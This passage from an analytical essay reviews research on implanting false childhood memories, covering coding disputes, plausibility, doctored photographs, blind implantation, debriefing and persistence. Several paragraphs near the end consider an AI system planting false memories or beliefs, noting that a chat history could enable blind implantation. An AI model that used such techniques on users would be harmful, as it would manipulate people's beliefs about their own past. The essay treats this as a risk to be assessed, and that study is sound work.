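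These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that a third of the participants remembered an entire event. Loftus and Pickrell used the phrase "entire events" to describe the original experiment. If half of the people with a supposed memory of getting lost do not recall getting lost, many of them have at most a fragment.

Drouin and colleagues set out the arguments against the list of details that Murphy and Greene (2025) made in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*. None of the participants with full memories mentioned their age, but people rarely do when they tell a story from childhood. Without age, the full memories contain an average of 2.70 of the five remaining details, or just over half. Murphy and Greene also object that the method gives the name of the shopping centre the same weight as being lost, and that it gives no credit for rich detail that was not in the suggested story, such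 as a vivid memory of the old woman's navy skirt.

The interviews may also have lowered the scores. In the interview that Murphy and colleagues published, the interviewer began by mentioning the time the participant "got lost in Market Cross Shopping Center". In ordinary conversation people do not repeat what the other person has just said, so some participants may have left out being lost, or the place, because the interviewer had already mentioned both.

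The published accounts of the reanalysis give core-detail scores only for the false event, not for true memories, so it is hard to know how low a score of 1.47 is. Many memories of real childhood events are fragments too, and a person might well score two out of six on a summary of a holiday they took.

### Participants who may really have been lost

Andrews and Brewin then looked for signs that participants were describing something that had happened to them. They marked any account of a relevant experience other than the suggested one, such as being lost somewhere else, being lost more than once, or being abandoned. They found such accounts in 31% of all the interviews. These came from 22 of the 43 participants with a coded false memory and 16 of the other 80. The share was about half for both full and partial false memories.

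Murphy and colleagues had checked for the same problem differently. They counted the participants who reported a memory in the first booklet, said at the second interview that they remembered the event, and still said so after the debriefing. Only three people met all three conditions, and excluding them lowers the rate from 35% to 33%.

The three-person count probably misses people, because someone may recall a real incident only after two interviews, or may give it up when a researcher explains that the story was invented. The 22-person count probably includes too many. A woman who once lost her mother at the beach might now picture the same panic in the aisles of Dunnes Stores, and that memory would be false even though the beach incident was real.

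*Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), a reply by Wade, Loftus and others, is largely about cases like hers. It argues that because people reconstruct their memories, we should expect false memories to contain pieces of real ones, along with general knowledge and guesswork. In the 1990s, Ira Hyman, who ran the punch bowl studies, had noticed that participants who talked about related experiences in the early interviews were more likely to end up with a false memory. On this view, the higher share of real experiences among people with false memories is a clue to how the procedure works. But we would also see a higher share if some of them were really remembering the beach, and the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

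Szojka and colleagues distinguish false memories, which are of events that never happened, from flawed memories, which get details of a real event wrong. A woman who thinks she got lost in Dunnes Stores when she actually got lost in another shop has a flawed memory. Her error is closer to the misinformation effect than to the implantation of a whole event, and it would be much less surprising.

Andrews and Brewin reached 4% by excluding possible true experiences, requiring a minimum of core details, and taking account of whether participants themselves claimed to remember. About five people remained after all three tests.

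Excluding people who may have had a similar real experience accounts for much of the drop in the rate, but the size of its effect depends on whether they are also removed from the total. Taking these 22 people out of the 43 leaves 21, which is 17% of the original 123 participants. But if people with a similar real experience are unsuitable for the study, all 38 of them should come out of the total too, including the 16 who did not form a false memory. The rate is then 21 out of 85, or 25%, which by coincidence matches the rate Loftus and Pickrell reported in 1995. Either way, this exclusion alone does not bring the rate anywhere near 4%, so most of the remaining drop must come from the other two tests.

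Those tests are reasonable for estimating how many people had a detailed memory of the suggested event that they themselves endorsed and that could not have come from anything real. They are too strict for estimating how many people had any false memory at all, because each test can exclude genuine false memories along with cases wrongly counted as false memories. The 4% is best read as the rate of the clearest cases, and the rate by most ordinary definitions is probably higher.

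### How far the coders agreed

All of the coded figures also depend on whether two people reading the same transcript would reach the same verdict. Psychologists usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if two coders would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.60 means they agreed on 80%.

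Agreement between Murphy and colleagues' coders was 0.60. For Andrews and Brewin the lowest value was 0.49, and their coders disagreed substantially about two of the six core details. Szojka and colleagues note that researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8, and they doubt that a new team using the same coding guide would reproduce either set of results. Their complaint that neither team drew attention to the problem is unfair to Murphy and colleagues, who listed the low agreement as a limitation and gave it as a reason to ask participants directly.

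Most of the coding disagreements in the Irish study were between neighbouring categories, such as no memory and partial memory. The boundary between those two matters most for the headline figure, because 33 of the 43 coded false memories were partial. A slightly stricter team could have reported a much lower rate without misreading anyone badly. Splitting the story into six details was meant to make the judgements more objective, but it did not solve the problem, probably because coders still had to decide whether "I feel like there was a lady" is an explicit recollection or an uncertain one.

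Participants' own reports avoid disagreements between coders, but we don't know what each participant meant by "remember" when answering yes or no. Some may have said no because their memory was faint, while others may have said yes because they were sure the event had happened. Agreement between the coders and the participants was also modest, with a kappa of 0.46. Brewin and Andrews recommend following up yes-or-no answers by asking people how confident they are in each part of the memory and where they think it came from. This would be slow, but it would probably tell us more than coding the same transcripts again.

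### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Everyone in this dispute accepts that suggestion can produce false memories and that most of the coded memories in the Irish study were partial. They also agree on how many participants said they remembered getting lost. Some of the remaining questions are factual, such as whether a participant once got lost in a shop, even if no one can now find out. Future studies could reduce this uncertainty by suggesting events that are much rarer or that cannot have happened. Wade and colleagues point out that other experiments have already produced memories of implausible and even impossible events, so real experiences cannot explain every such memory. Whether independent coders can reproduce the 35% or the 4% is also a factual question, and it would be fairly easy to answer.

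How much of a story a person must recall to have a false memory of it, whether they must be confident, and whether the memory may borrow images from a real event are questions of definition. Experiments can't settle them, and the sensible answers depend on what one is worried about. A court assessing a witness needs to know how often suggestion produces a detailed memory that the witness will swear to, and for that purpose 35% is misleadingly high. Someone studying how memory goes wrong has good reason to include in the count the woman who moved her panic from the beach to the shop.

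The abstract of *Still Lost in the Mall* blurs the distinction between beliefs and memories by describing the 35% as people who developed "false beliefs or memories", which is not what the Irish team counted. Including beliefs raises the figure to 66%, while the 35% counts memories that many of the participants themselves denied having. The reply's point that low rates can still matter in practice is stronger, since 4% of a million people is 40,000.

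Belief may matter more than memory when assessing what a persuader could make people believe about themselves. Murphy and colleagues argue that the consequences of a false memory depend mostly on whether the person thinks the event happened. Scoboria and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 1,369 people who had received false suggestions about childhood experiences with food. In that analysis, once people believed the suggestion strongly enough, also remembering the event made no further difference to their behaviour.

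This would make 66% the most relevant number in the table, but it also has the weakest support as a measure of persuasion. Brewin and Andrews point out that implantation studies do not systematically measure what participants believed beforehand. A person with no memory of getting lost in a shop might still say it probably happened at some point. The Irish team did not ask a comparison group who had never heard the story, so we don't know how many of the 66% would have said yes anyway.

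## Conditions that implanted memories need

Rates also differ because some procedures work better than others. Szojka and colleagues point out that an implantation study creates many favourable conditions for a single false story, and conclude that implanting a memory is far from easy. They are probably right, but researchers have tested some of these conditions much better than others, and false memories have sometimes formed without one or another of them.

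### Plausibility

According to the main accounts of how false memories form, a person must first find the event plausible. They also need some idea of how such an event usually goes, which psychologists call a script. Someone who went to church every week as a child can picture one more service much more easily than someone who never went.

Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997), in *Planting False Childhood Memories*, tested both ideas together. Each of 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students heard three true stories and two false ones about when they were eight. One false story described a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish one. Seven Catholics but no Jews remembered only the Catholic ritual, while three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish one. Two students remembered both.

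In a second experiment, 20 people each read a younger sibling or other close relative one true story and two false ones, about getting lost in a mall and receiving an enema. This produced three false memories, all of the mall. Three is too few to conclude much, since all three would be of the mall one time in eight even if the two stories were equally easy to implant. Scoboria and colleagues add that using a sibling as the interviewer instead of a trained researcher may have helped keep the rate for the enema at zero. Still, the result fits a later experiment on 39 children aged five to twelve in *Planting false childhood memories in children* (Pezdek and Hodge, 1999). Most of the children remembered neither false event, but those who did were far more likely to remember the plausible one.

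None of these experiments separates plausibility from script knowledge, because a Catholic ritual is both more plausible and more familiar to a Catholic. Hart and Schooler (2006) found the same problem in work by Mazzoni and colleagues, who made an unlikely event seem plausible but also told participants how such an event unfolds. Either kind of information, or both together, might have produced the effect.

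Plausibility also varies from person to person. Research cited by Scoboria and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of American undergraduates think it plausible that they suffered childhood abuse they do not remember. Plausibility can also change. In *When plausibility manipulations work* (2012), people who repeatedly imagined events described as rare came to find them more plausible for themselves, but the experiment found no sign that imagining an event made people believe it had happened. Low plausibility therefore makes a false memory less likely but does not rule it out.

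### A source with no reason to lie

A participant who doesn't remember getting lost has to explain why her mother says she did. Her mother was there, and nobody gains anything from the story, so the participant may reasonably conclude that she has forgotten. She may then apply a lower standard when judging whether an image that comes to mind is a memory. Scoboria and colleagues note that some participants instead decide that the event must have happened to a brother.

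Direct evidence for this condition is thin because most implantation studies tell every participant that a relative described the events, which leaves no comparison group. In one experiment, participants who were told that all six of their false events came from their parents formed more and stronger false beliefs than those who were told that only some did. That difference disappeared in a second experiment, which added two true events. There, participants who were told that exactly half of the events came from their parents believed the most, perhaps because a precise figure sounded more credible.

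### Personal details, imagination and photographs

Scoboria and colleagues also grouped their 423 transcripts by the techniques the original researchers had used. The rates below include partial memories, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Technique | False memories with it | False memories without it |
|---|---|---|
| True personal details in the story | 39.6% (32 to 47) | 24.0% (19 to 30) |
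| Guided imagination | 37.3% (32 to 43) | 19.0% (13 to 25) |
| Doctored photograph of the event | 25.9% (20 to 32) | 33.6% (28 to 40) |
| Personal details and imagination, with no such photograph | 46.1% (36 to 56) | 26.3% (22 to 31) |

A true personal detail, such as the name of the participant's teacher, can help implant a false memory by making the story seem well informed. It can also bring back real memories of the teacher and the classroom, so the participant only has to add the incident. Transcripts from studies that used such details contained more imagery but no more emotion.

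Some experimental evidence suggests that personal details make false memories more common. Desjardins and Scoboria (2007), in *You and your best friend Suzy put Slime in Ms. Smollett's desk*, assigned 43 participants to four versions of a story about putting a toy in a teacher's desk. The versions included details from the participant's own life, specific details of the event, both or neither. The results supported this idea, but each version had only about 11 readers.

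Guided imagination supplies the sights and sounds that people look for when they judge whether something is a memory. In implantation studies, it usually means that an interviewer has the participant imagine the supposed scene and asks about the place, the people and the weather. Scoboria and colleagues could not tell which part of this procedure matters. Participants in studies that used guided imagination told more coherent stories, and coherence was the transcript feature most strongly linked to imagination.

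In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) pasted childhood pictures of 20 New Zealand students into a photograph of a hot air balloon ride. People tend to trust photographs as records of the past, so the researchers expected many students to accept the invented ride as real. By the third interview, half of them remembered it at least partly, although these ten were on average only 45% confident that it had happened.

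Garry and Wade (2005), in *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, then compared a doctored photograph of the balloon ride with a short written description of it. The description produced more false memories. Their explanation is that a photograph constrains the imagination by fixing who was in the basket and what everyone was wearing. Someone reading a description can fill in their father's old jacket and the local showground, and details from their own life feel more like memories. A student can also realise that a photograph is doctored, for instance by recognising the picture of their father from another family snapshot.

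A genuine photograph seems to have the opposite effect. When the psychologist Stephen Lindsay and colleagues told students that the students had once put slime in a teacher's desk, those who were also given a real photograph formed more false memories than those who only read the story. This experiment produced the highest rate that Scoboria and colleagues found among healthy young adults, 65%. A real photograph may work much like a teacher's name, since it reminds people of the period without showing anything that conflicts with the invented event.

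The comparisons in the table are correlational. Nobody randomly assigned the 423 participants to receive personal details or not, so studies that used such details may also have had more persuasive interviewers or events that were easier to implant. The photograph row has the same problem. Every study in the pool that used a doctored photograph showed a balloon ride, so the row might reflect how hard it is to implant a balloon ride. Garry and Wade's experiment is better evidence about photographs because both of its groups heard about the same event.

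The 46.1% is less certain than its interval implies, because the interval treats 89 people from three studies as a simple random sample and ignores differences between the studies. Scoboria and colleagues also combined these three conditions after seeing that each was associated with more false memories, which tends to exaggerate a combined effect. Even so, the strength of the suggestion probably matters. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and others in which 27% of participants formed false memories or beliefs after mildly suggestive interviews and 56% did after strongly suggestive ones.

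### Repetition

Many participants who form a false memory recall nothing at first. One student in the balloon study initially reported "no memory whatsoever" of the ride. By the third interview, the student was fairly certain that it took place at the local school, cost about ten dollars and was probably on a Saturday, and that their mother was on the ground taking a photograph.

The overall rates often rise over repeated interviews too. In the study by Wade and colleagues, 35% of the students had at least a partial memory of the balloon after the first interview and 50% after the third. Drouin and colleagues report similar growth in other experiments. Hyman told 51 students about events such as the spilled punch bowl, and the share who remembered rose from zero to 17.6% and then 25.4% over three interviews. In a Norwegian version of the balloon study, which used a doctored photograph of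 a Viking ship ride, the rate rose from 20% to 40%. The balloon and Viking studies had only 20 participants each, so their increases amount to three and four people.

This growth fits the gradual failure of source monitoring that Loftus and Pickrell described. But the later interviews in these studies also involved more imagining and encouragement, and participants in the balloon study spent a few minutes each night trying to recover the missing memory. We cannot tell how much the repetition itself contributed.

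In Hyman's study, recall of true events also improved, from 88.7% to 95.1%. Some of the rise in recall of false events may therefore reflect extra effort or a growing willingness to report faint impressions. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because recall increased by about 25 points for false events and six for true ones, although recall of true events had little room to improve.

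Later interviews may also produce fewer new false memories. Stephen Porter's group told 77 students about events such as a serious animal attack. Of those who formed a false memory, 35% did so in the first interview, 50% in the second and 15% in the third. In the original mall study, the number of people with a false memory did not grow between the two interviews.

### Nothing that contradicts the story

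People often reject a false event because they think they would remember it if it had happened. Ghetti and Alexander (2004) examine this strategy in *If it happened I would remember it*. *Children's Use of Memory Editing Strategies to Reject Source Misinformation* (2018) describes a related process, in which people work out what details a real memory should contain and reject the event if the details that come to mind don't match. A woman who is told that she got lost in a particular shop as a small child might reject the story because she recalls that the shop opened when she was twelve.

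Implantation studies are designed so that neither check works well. The invented events usually date from early childhood, a period adults expect to remember poorly, and interviewers tell participants that forgetting is normal. Participants in the mall study also agreed not to discuss the events with anyone, so no other relative could contradict the story. Weakening these checks probably matters a great deal, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect, because researchers trying to create a false memory have good reason to keep contrary evidence out.

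### Blind implantation

*A New Method to Implant False Autobiographical Memories* (Otgaar, Moldoveanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced blind implantation, a procedure that doesn't involve a relative. Participants first say which of 20 childhood events they experienced. A week later they receive a list of five events that they supposedly reported. Four are true, but they had said the fifth never happened. They rate their belief in each event and their memory of it from 1 to 8, try to imagine the event, and rate both again.

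The procedure relies on memory blindness, people's failure to notice when someone has altered what they reported earlier. The suggestion seems to come from the participants themselves, so they have no relative's account to doubt. The procedure needs only a record of what someone said before, which an AI system with a long chat history would have.

The first experiment used the story that the participant's swimming costume had once fallen off at a pool. Otgaar and colleagues analysed 99 students who had denied that this had happened. Of these, 25% developed a false belief and 9% a false memory. After the students imagined the event, 24% had a false belief and 11% a false memory.

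The 9% rate for false memories is hard to compare with rates from interviews because a false memory required a memory rating of at least 5 and a belief rating exactly equal to it. Someone who rated belief at 8 and memory at 7 counted as having only a false belief. Under the same rule, students counted as remembering only 33% to 46% of the true events, so the 9% probably understates how many of them felt they remembered something.

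Blind implantation has a problem similar to the one with informants, because it trusts the participant's first answer. One student described a trip to some salt lakes where his briefs started to slip and he caught them just in time. He could have been remembering a real near miss that he had reasonably not counted the first time he was asked.

Bücken and colleagues later ran the procedure with 294 people, mostly Belgian students, using either the swimming story or one about breaking something valuable in a shop. After participants imagined the event, 15% had a false belief and 3.4% a false memory. The researchers asked again a day later. Among the 139 participants who had done an unrelated task in between, 22.3% had a false belief and 2.9% a false memory, so asking again seems to have increased false beliefs but not false memories.

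The procedure also makes it easy to vary the event. For *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency* (2026), Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues screened 855 people and analysed data from 103 who had denied the relevant events. They told each participant that he or she had reported either losing a toy (highly plausible) or almost drowning in the ocean (less plausible). They also varied whether the event had supposedly happened once or repeatedly. Rates of false beliefs and memories ranged from 9.1% to 52%, depending on the event and the suggested frequency.

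The highest figure in that range is a rate of false belief, not false memory. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) gives the rates of false belief for each group.

| Suggested event | Happened once | Happened repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a toy | 52% | 38.5% |
| Almost drowning in the ocean | 10% | 22.7% |

False memories were less common, at 9.1% to 16% before participants imagined the event, and did not differ reliably between the groups. Plausibility clearly affected belief only when the event had supposedly happened once. Otgaar and colleagues had earlier found that students were more likely to believe they had lost their swimming costume once (37.5%) than repeatedly (16.9%). They suggest that students told it had happened repeatedly thought they would have remembered it. That may be so, but belief was higher for repeated near-drownings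 than for a single one, which doesn't fit this explanation unless the difference is noise. Each group had only 22 to 30 people.

The 52% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it represents 13 of 25 people and nearly every child loses a toy at some point. Someone who answered "no" on a checklist and accepted a week later that they had probably lost one may have been correcting a careless answer. Near-drowning is a much better test, because few people would forget it.

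Imagination had no statistically significant effect in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the large difference in the pooled transcripts. The sample was smaller than planned, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Briefly imagining an event from written instructions is also a much weaker procedure than imagining it over several sessions with an interviewer. The pooled difference may also have come partly from other features of the studies. More blind implantation experiments could settle this fairly cheaply if they assigned some participants to imagine the event repeatedly.

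### Who is susceptible

There is only weak evidence that the minority who form an implanted memory are a suggestible type of person. Hyman and James Billings interviewed 66 students about a false childhood event and, in a separate session, gave them four questionnaires measuring creative imagination, absorption (how easily someone gets lost in an experience), dissociation (lapses such as arriving somewhere with no memory of the journey) and the wish to make a good impression. Students with higher scores for creative imagination and dissociation were more likely to form a false memory.

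Both links make sense, since vivid imaginers produce more convincing images and people with frequent lapses have more reason to trust someone else's account. But only about 18 students formed a false memory, and a correlation based on 66 people has a margin of error of roughly ±0.24. Even a correlation of 0.4, which would be high for a personality questionnaire, would account for only 16% of the variation between people, too little to predict who will remember the punch bowl. The choice of event can matter far more. In the experiment by Moldoveanu and colleagues, belief in a single event fell from 52% for the lost toy to 10% for a near-drowning.

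We also can't learn much from the pooled studies about who else might be susceptible, because their participants were mostly female undergraduates. Scoboria and colleagues suspect that people seeking help for psychological symptoms are more vulnerable to suggestion, but they could not test this with student volunteers.

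## How long false memories last and whether they can be undone

Researchers who implant a false memory normally tell the participant the truth at the end of the final interview, as professional codes of ethics require. Psychologists therefore know quite a lot about what happens to a false memory when someone corrects it, but much less about how long it would last if nobody did.

### Four months without a correction

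Greene and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that uncorrected false memories can last for months or years, but these studies reveal little about people like the participants in the mall study. One tested children after a year, and another concerned brief exposure to misinformation, which is very different from an adult coming to remember a whole invented event.

A better test for adults comes from an experiment that withheld the truth for four months. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) gave 120 of 180 students in the Netherlands false feedback that they had once got sick after eating egg salad. The students thought they had signed up for research on food and personality. The researchers excluded five students whose parents confirmed that this sickness had really happened.

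Of the 117 remaining students who had received the suggestion, 41 counted as "believers", meaning that their confidence in the event had risen and they said they either believed in it or remembered it. Their average rise was 3.29 points on an 8-point scale, far more than in most imagination studies. Only three of the 41 said they remembered getting sick.

The session ended with a fake debriefing that did not reveal the deception. Four months later, a different experimenter invited the students to an apparently unrelated taste test, and 35 of the believers came. They were still much more confident that they had got sick than the students who had rejected the suggestion or never received it. A single false report about someone's childhood can therefore change what they believe for at least four months without further suggestion. But three reported memories are too few to show whether false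 memories last as long.

### From belief to behaviour

At the fake debriefing, Geraerts and colleagues also served free sandwiches. An experimenter who didn't know which students had received the suggestion recorded what each student took. Believers ate 0.63 standard deviations fewer egg salad sandwiches than the control group, but students who had rejected the suggestion also ate fewer, by 0.81 standard deviations. Perhaps just thinking about getting sick from egg salad is enough to put people off it briefly.

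The effect on the nonbelievers had disappeared by the taste test four months later. The believers still ate less egg salad than the nonbelievers (by 0.44 standard deviations) and the control group (by 0.66). No group averaged even one egg salad sandwich per person at either session.

The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger than the evidence for the later one, because the researchers could randomly assign who received the suggestion but not who believed it. Students who had never much liked egg salad may have found the suggestion easier to believe, and they would have eaten less egg salad four months later anyway. Comparing everyone who received the suggestion with the control group would avoid this problem, but Geraerts and colleagues report the later results only for believers and nonbelievers separately.

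*The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) combined data from this experiment and seven similar ones. Of the 1,369 participants, 832 had received a false suggestion that they had once loved a food or gotten sick from it. Bernstein and colleagues wanted to know whether the suggestion changed people's tastes directly or only by changing what they believed about their past.

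They measured each link with a standardised coefficient, which runs from roughly 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The link from suggestion to increased belief was 0.24, and the link from increased belief to food preference was 0.26. If suggestion works only through belief, its total effect on preference should be the product of the two:

0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

The measured total effect was also 0.06, and it fell to about zero (−0.01) once the analysis accounted for belief. Results were similar for what people intended to eat at a party or restaurant, where the link from belief to intention was 0.19. Remembering the event as well as believing in it made little further difference.

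These effects are modest. The coefficient of 0.24 means the suggestion raised average belief by about half a standard deviation. The coefficient of 0.06 means food preferences differed by only about an eighth of a standard deviation between people who received a suggestion and people who did not. Suggestions of having loved a food worked better than suggestions of having got sick from it.

The claim that suggestion works only through belief is plausible but not secure. The analysis did not adjust for how much participants had liked the food at the start, because some of the experiments hadn't recorded it. As in the four-month comparison, a dislike of egg salad could be causing the belief instead of the other way round. All the measures also came from questionnaires that participants filled in immediately after the suggestion. When Geraerts and colleagues watched what students actually ate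 that day, nonbelievers avoided egg salad just as much as believers, which is hard to explain if suggestion works only through belief.

Few researchers have looked at behaviour. In a later experiment on peach yogurt, Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues could cite only two studies that had measured any effect of a false childhood event beyond what people said about their memories. Avoiding a sandwich filling is also a very small sacrifice. The food studies are reasonable evidence that a false belief about the past can influence small choices for some months, but they provide little evidence about whether someone would cut off a parent because of one.

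### Telling participants the truth

When researchers do reveal the deception, most participants change their minds quickly. At the end of the Irish mall study, Murphy and colleagues told participants that one of the four stories was invented and asked them to guess which. The mall story was picked by 85%, compared with 79% in the original study. In both studies, some may have guessed or worked it out by elimination. Still, two thirds of the Irish participants had just said that they remembered the mall event or believed it had happened, so at least half of all participants must have accepted the story and then, minutes later, identified it as the fake.

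The interviewers then told participants that the research team, not their relative, had made up the event. They also described the original mall study, how memory can go wrong, and how remembering differs from believing. Greene and colleagues asked participants whether they still remembered the event or believed it had happened, and asked again by email three days later.

| Participants' own reports | Before debriefing | Just after | Three days later |
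|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered getting lost | 13.8% | 11% | 6% |
| Believed it had happened | 52%, not counting those who remembered it | 6.8% | 8% |
| Either or both | 66% | 14% | 12% |

Belief fell sharply right after the debriefing, while memories faded more slowly. The fall in belief was probably even larger than the table shows, because before the debriefing the interviewers did not ask people who remembered the event whether they also believed it had happened, and presumably most did.

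Memory may have declined more slowly because people needed time to reconsider, or because it is embarrassing to retract a memory minutes after describing it. One participant said they still had a gut feeling that the event was real because they had spent so much time constructing it. By the third day, only two of the 101 people who replied both remembered the event and believed it had happened. These two seemed to think they had got lost in different circumstances from those in the story, so they may have been remembering something real.

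Some participants may never have had the false memories they later seemed to lose. In the follow-up survey, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer, so part of the improvement could come from people who stopped pretending. But the fall in belief was far too large for this to explain much of it.

The memories that survived tended to be richer. The six people who still reported a memory after three days had earlier rated it an average of 4.08 out of 10 for features such as clarity, sound and ease of recall, compared with 2.68 among everyone else. Six people is a very small group, but the pattern was the same immediately after the debriefing. If the pattern holds up, a procedure that produced more vivid false memories would also make them harder to correct.

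The Irish result is better than other research on corrections might suggest. People who read that arson caused a fire, for example, often still believe it after the newspaper withdraws the claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed participants invented news stories again, told them the stories were made up, and gave them true information on the same topics. False memories of the stories fell from 12% to 7.25%, so more than half remained.

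Corrections seem to work better when they are specific. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2022) tested different debriefings on 373 people who had received misinformation about an event. Some participants still endorsed the false details a week later, but when the debriefing named and described the misinformation, its effect disappeared. The Irish interviewers could also say who had invented the story and why.

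### Correction when nobody knows what happened

A police officer or therapist usually can't give such a specific correction, because they don't know whether the event happened. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tested two techniques that don't require this knowledge. They first interviewed participants three times, in a mildly or strongly suggestive way, about invented but plausible childhood events, such as running away or having an accident.

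In the next interview, the researchers used source sensitisation, reminding participants that what feels like a memory can come from a photograph or a family story. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeated questioning can create false memories. False memory rates fell from 27% to about 15% for mildly suggested events and from 56% to about 25% for strongly suggested ones, returning to the levels seen after the first interview. True memories changed much less, so participants had not simply come to doubt all their memories.

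In *Can Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Be Reversed Again?*, Wachendörfer, Heinz and Oeberst (2025) ran an extended version of the experiment. Both techniques again reduced false memories without harming the quality of true ones.

However, the techniques worked much less well on belief. According to Greene and colleagues, after both techniques, about 60% of the strongly suggestive group in the 2021 experiment still accepted that the event had happened. Plausibly, this is because participants had learned to distrust their mental images but had no new reason to distrust their parents, who had apparently reported the event. A woman could conclude that she had only imagined her memory of a car accident and still be sure that the accident had happened.

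The researchers later revealed the truth in a full debriefing, and a year after the interviews only 5% of participants still had a false memory. Greene and colleagues put the share who either remembered or accepted the event at about a quarter, which is a lot after a debriefing and a year in which to ask their parents. Some of them may have been right, since the researchers had chosen common childhood events that parents could have forgotten.

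Bücken and colleagues tried a more active version of source sensitisation on false reports from blind implantation. Half the participants watched a video about false memories and then practised telling sources apart. In one exercise, they watched a film of a theft, read a witness's account of it, and had to say which details they had seen and which they had only read. In another, they imagined a dog joining a family on a walk and later had to say whether a dog had appeared in the film. The other half learned how playing music affects the brain and played Tetris.

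The training made no difference, with 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the control group reporting a false belief or memory afterwards. The researchers had hoped to halve the rate. For false beliefs, their data rule out a reduction that large, but not one of about a third. The result for false memories alone is inconclusive because there were only seven in one group and four in the other.

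Bücken and colleagues propose that people may find it harder to doubt a suggestion that seems to be their own, or that the exercises may have been so easy that they made participants overconfident. It probably also matters that most of the false reports were beliefs without memories. Training people to examine where a mental image came from won't help much if they have no image and are relying on what they supposedly said last week. On this reading, the study doesn't really conflict with the 2021 experiment, where belief was also the part that source sensitisation failed to remove.

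Even after the researchers told participants that one of the five events was false, many could not identify it. In the trained group, 69.3% chose the correct event, compared with 61.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone else chose an event they had originally said was true. Their average confidence was 5.23 out of 8, almost as high as the 5.46 among those who chose correctly. A vague warning that something in a person's past is false can therefore lead them to reject something real.

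Vague warnings have a similar drawback in experiments on the misinformation effect. In research that Bücken and colleagues review, telling people they had received misleading information cut their errors by about half. But warnings sometimes made people who had not been misled less accurate, because they started to doubt correct memories. Educational videos about how memory works seem safer in this respect but are less effective. In two experiments by Spearing and colleagues, such a video raised accuracy on the misleading questions from about 59% to 64% and from about 56% to 62%.

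### Who would correct a false memory outside the laboratory

The Irish interviewers could correct the mall story so effectively because their own team had written it. They knew it was false, could explain where its details came from, and had every reason to tell the truth. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that after psychotherapy or a police interview, nobody may be able to say with confidence that an event did not happen or explain how the idea of it arose.

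In ordinary life, many people would ask a relative about a childhood event, and a firm denial would probably persuade most of them that it hadn't happened. Almost none of the Irish participants had discussed the mall story with the relative who supposedly reported it, because the study discouraged this. Relatives are not always sure, however, and several of the Irish informants later worried that they had confused the participant with a brother or sister. Relatives may also believe the false story themselves, as Piaget's parents did.

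A relative also can't correct a belief that they never hear about. Someone who formed a false belief about their childhood in private conversations with a therapist or an AI system might not mention it to anyone who knew them as a child. If they believe that a parent abused them, they have good reason not to treat the parent's denial as decisive. Physical evidence can occasionally settle the question, as it did for the woman whose medical examination showed that she had never been pregnant, but most childhood events leave no such evidence.

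## Whether laboratory rates can set an upper limit

It is tempting to find the implantation studies reassuring. If false testimony from relatives and weeks of coaching fail with most people, perhaps an AI system could not permanently change what most people believe about themselves either. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The laboratory rates measure how many people form false memories.
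2. The laboratory procedures were close to the strongest possible.
3. AI systems have no means of suggestion that those procedures lacked.
4. Other beliefs that people hold about themselves are no easier to change than their memories.
5. Lasting change is no more common than the change researchers first measured.

If all five premises are true, the laboratory rate is an upper limit on the share of people whose beliefs about themselves an AI system could durably change. The argument needs every premise. If premise 4 is false, for example, AI systems might rarely implant memories but easily change what people think of their own character. Experiments on implanted memories provide direct evidence on premises 1 and 2, but they can't settle premises 3 to 5, which depend on evidence about AI systems, other kinds of belief and longer periods.

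Premise 1 is roughly true of memories but not of beliefs. The Irish mall study affected between 4% and 66% of its participants, depending on the counting rule, and the two pooled estimates for full false memories are 15% and 22%. If a few participants really did get lost in a shop, the true rate is lower than the published one, which still works as a loose upper limit. A more serious problem is that most of the 66% believed the mall story without remembering it, so a limit on false memories does not apply to them. Also, only four of the 61 studies that Brewin and Andrews reviewed included older adults. The argument is therefore safest when restricted to detailed false memories in healthy young volunteers, where the rate is about 15%.

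### The dispute over an "upper bound"

Brewin and Andrews wrote that "the upper bound would seem to be about 15% of participants." Nash and colleagues replied that it was "dangerously misleading" to claim that the data give an upper bound on people's susceptibility to memory errors.

The two groups probably meant different things by the phrase. Brewin and Andrews added that the actual figure may be lower, because researchers find memories in transcripts more readily than participants report having them. There, 15% is the most that researchers can claim to have achieved in these experiments. Nash and colleagues took the 15% figure as a limit on how suggestible people are. A figure can overstate past successes and still underestimate what more suggestion would do.

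The 15% figure averages experiments whose rates of full memories run from 3% to 26%, so it isn't a maximum even for the experiments themselves. It combines weak and strong procedures, and the strong ones can exceed it. In one study by Hyman and Pentland, 9% of the students who simply thought about the spilled punch bowl formed a clear memory, compared with 25% of those who were guided in imagining it.

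Nash and colleagues argue that all of these procedures were a "weak analog" of the techniques that some therapists used to recover memories. In a typical study, a graduate student in their twenties, with little authority, meets a volunteer a few times over a week or two. The volunteer is not searching for the cause of her problems, and nobody spends months telling her that she has buried a trauma. Nash and colleagues expect that more sessions would produce more and stronger false memories. According to Drouin and colleagues, Murphy and Greene likewise describe the laboratory method as "light-touch."

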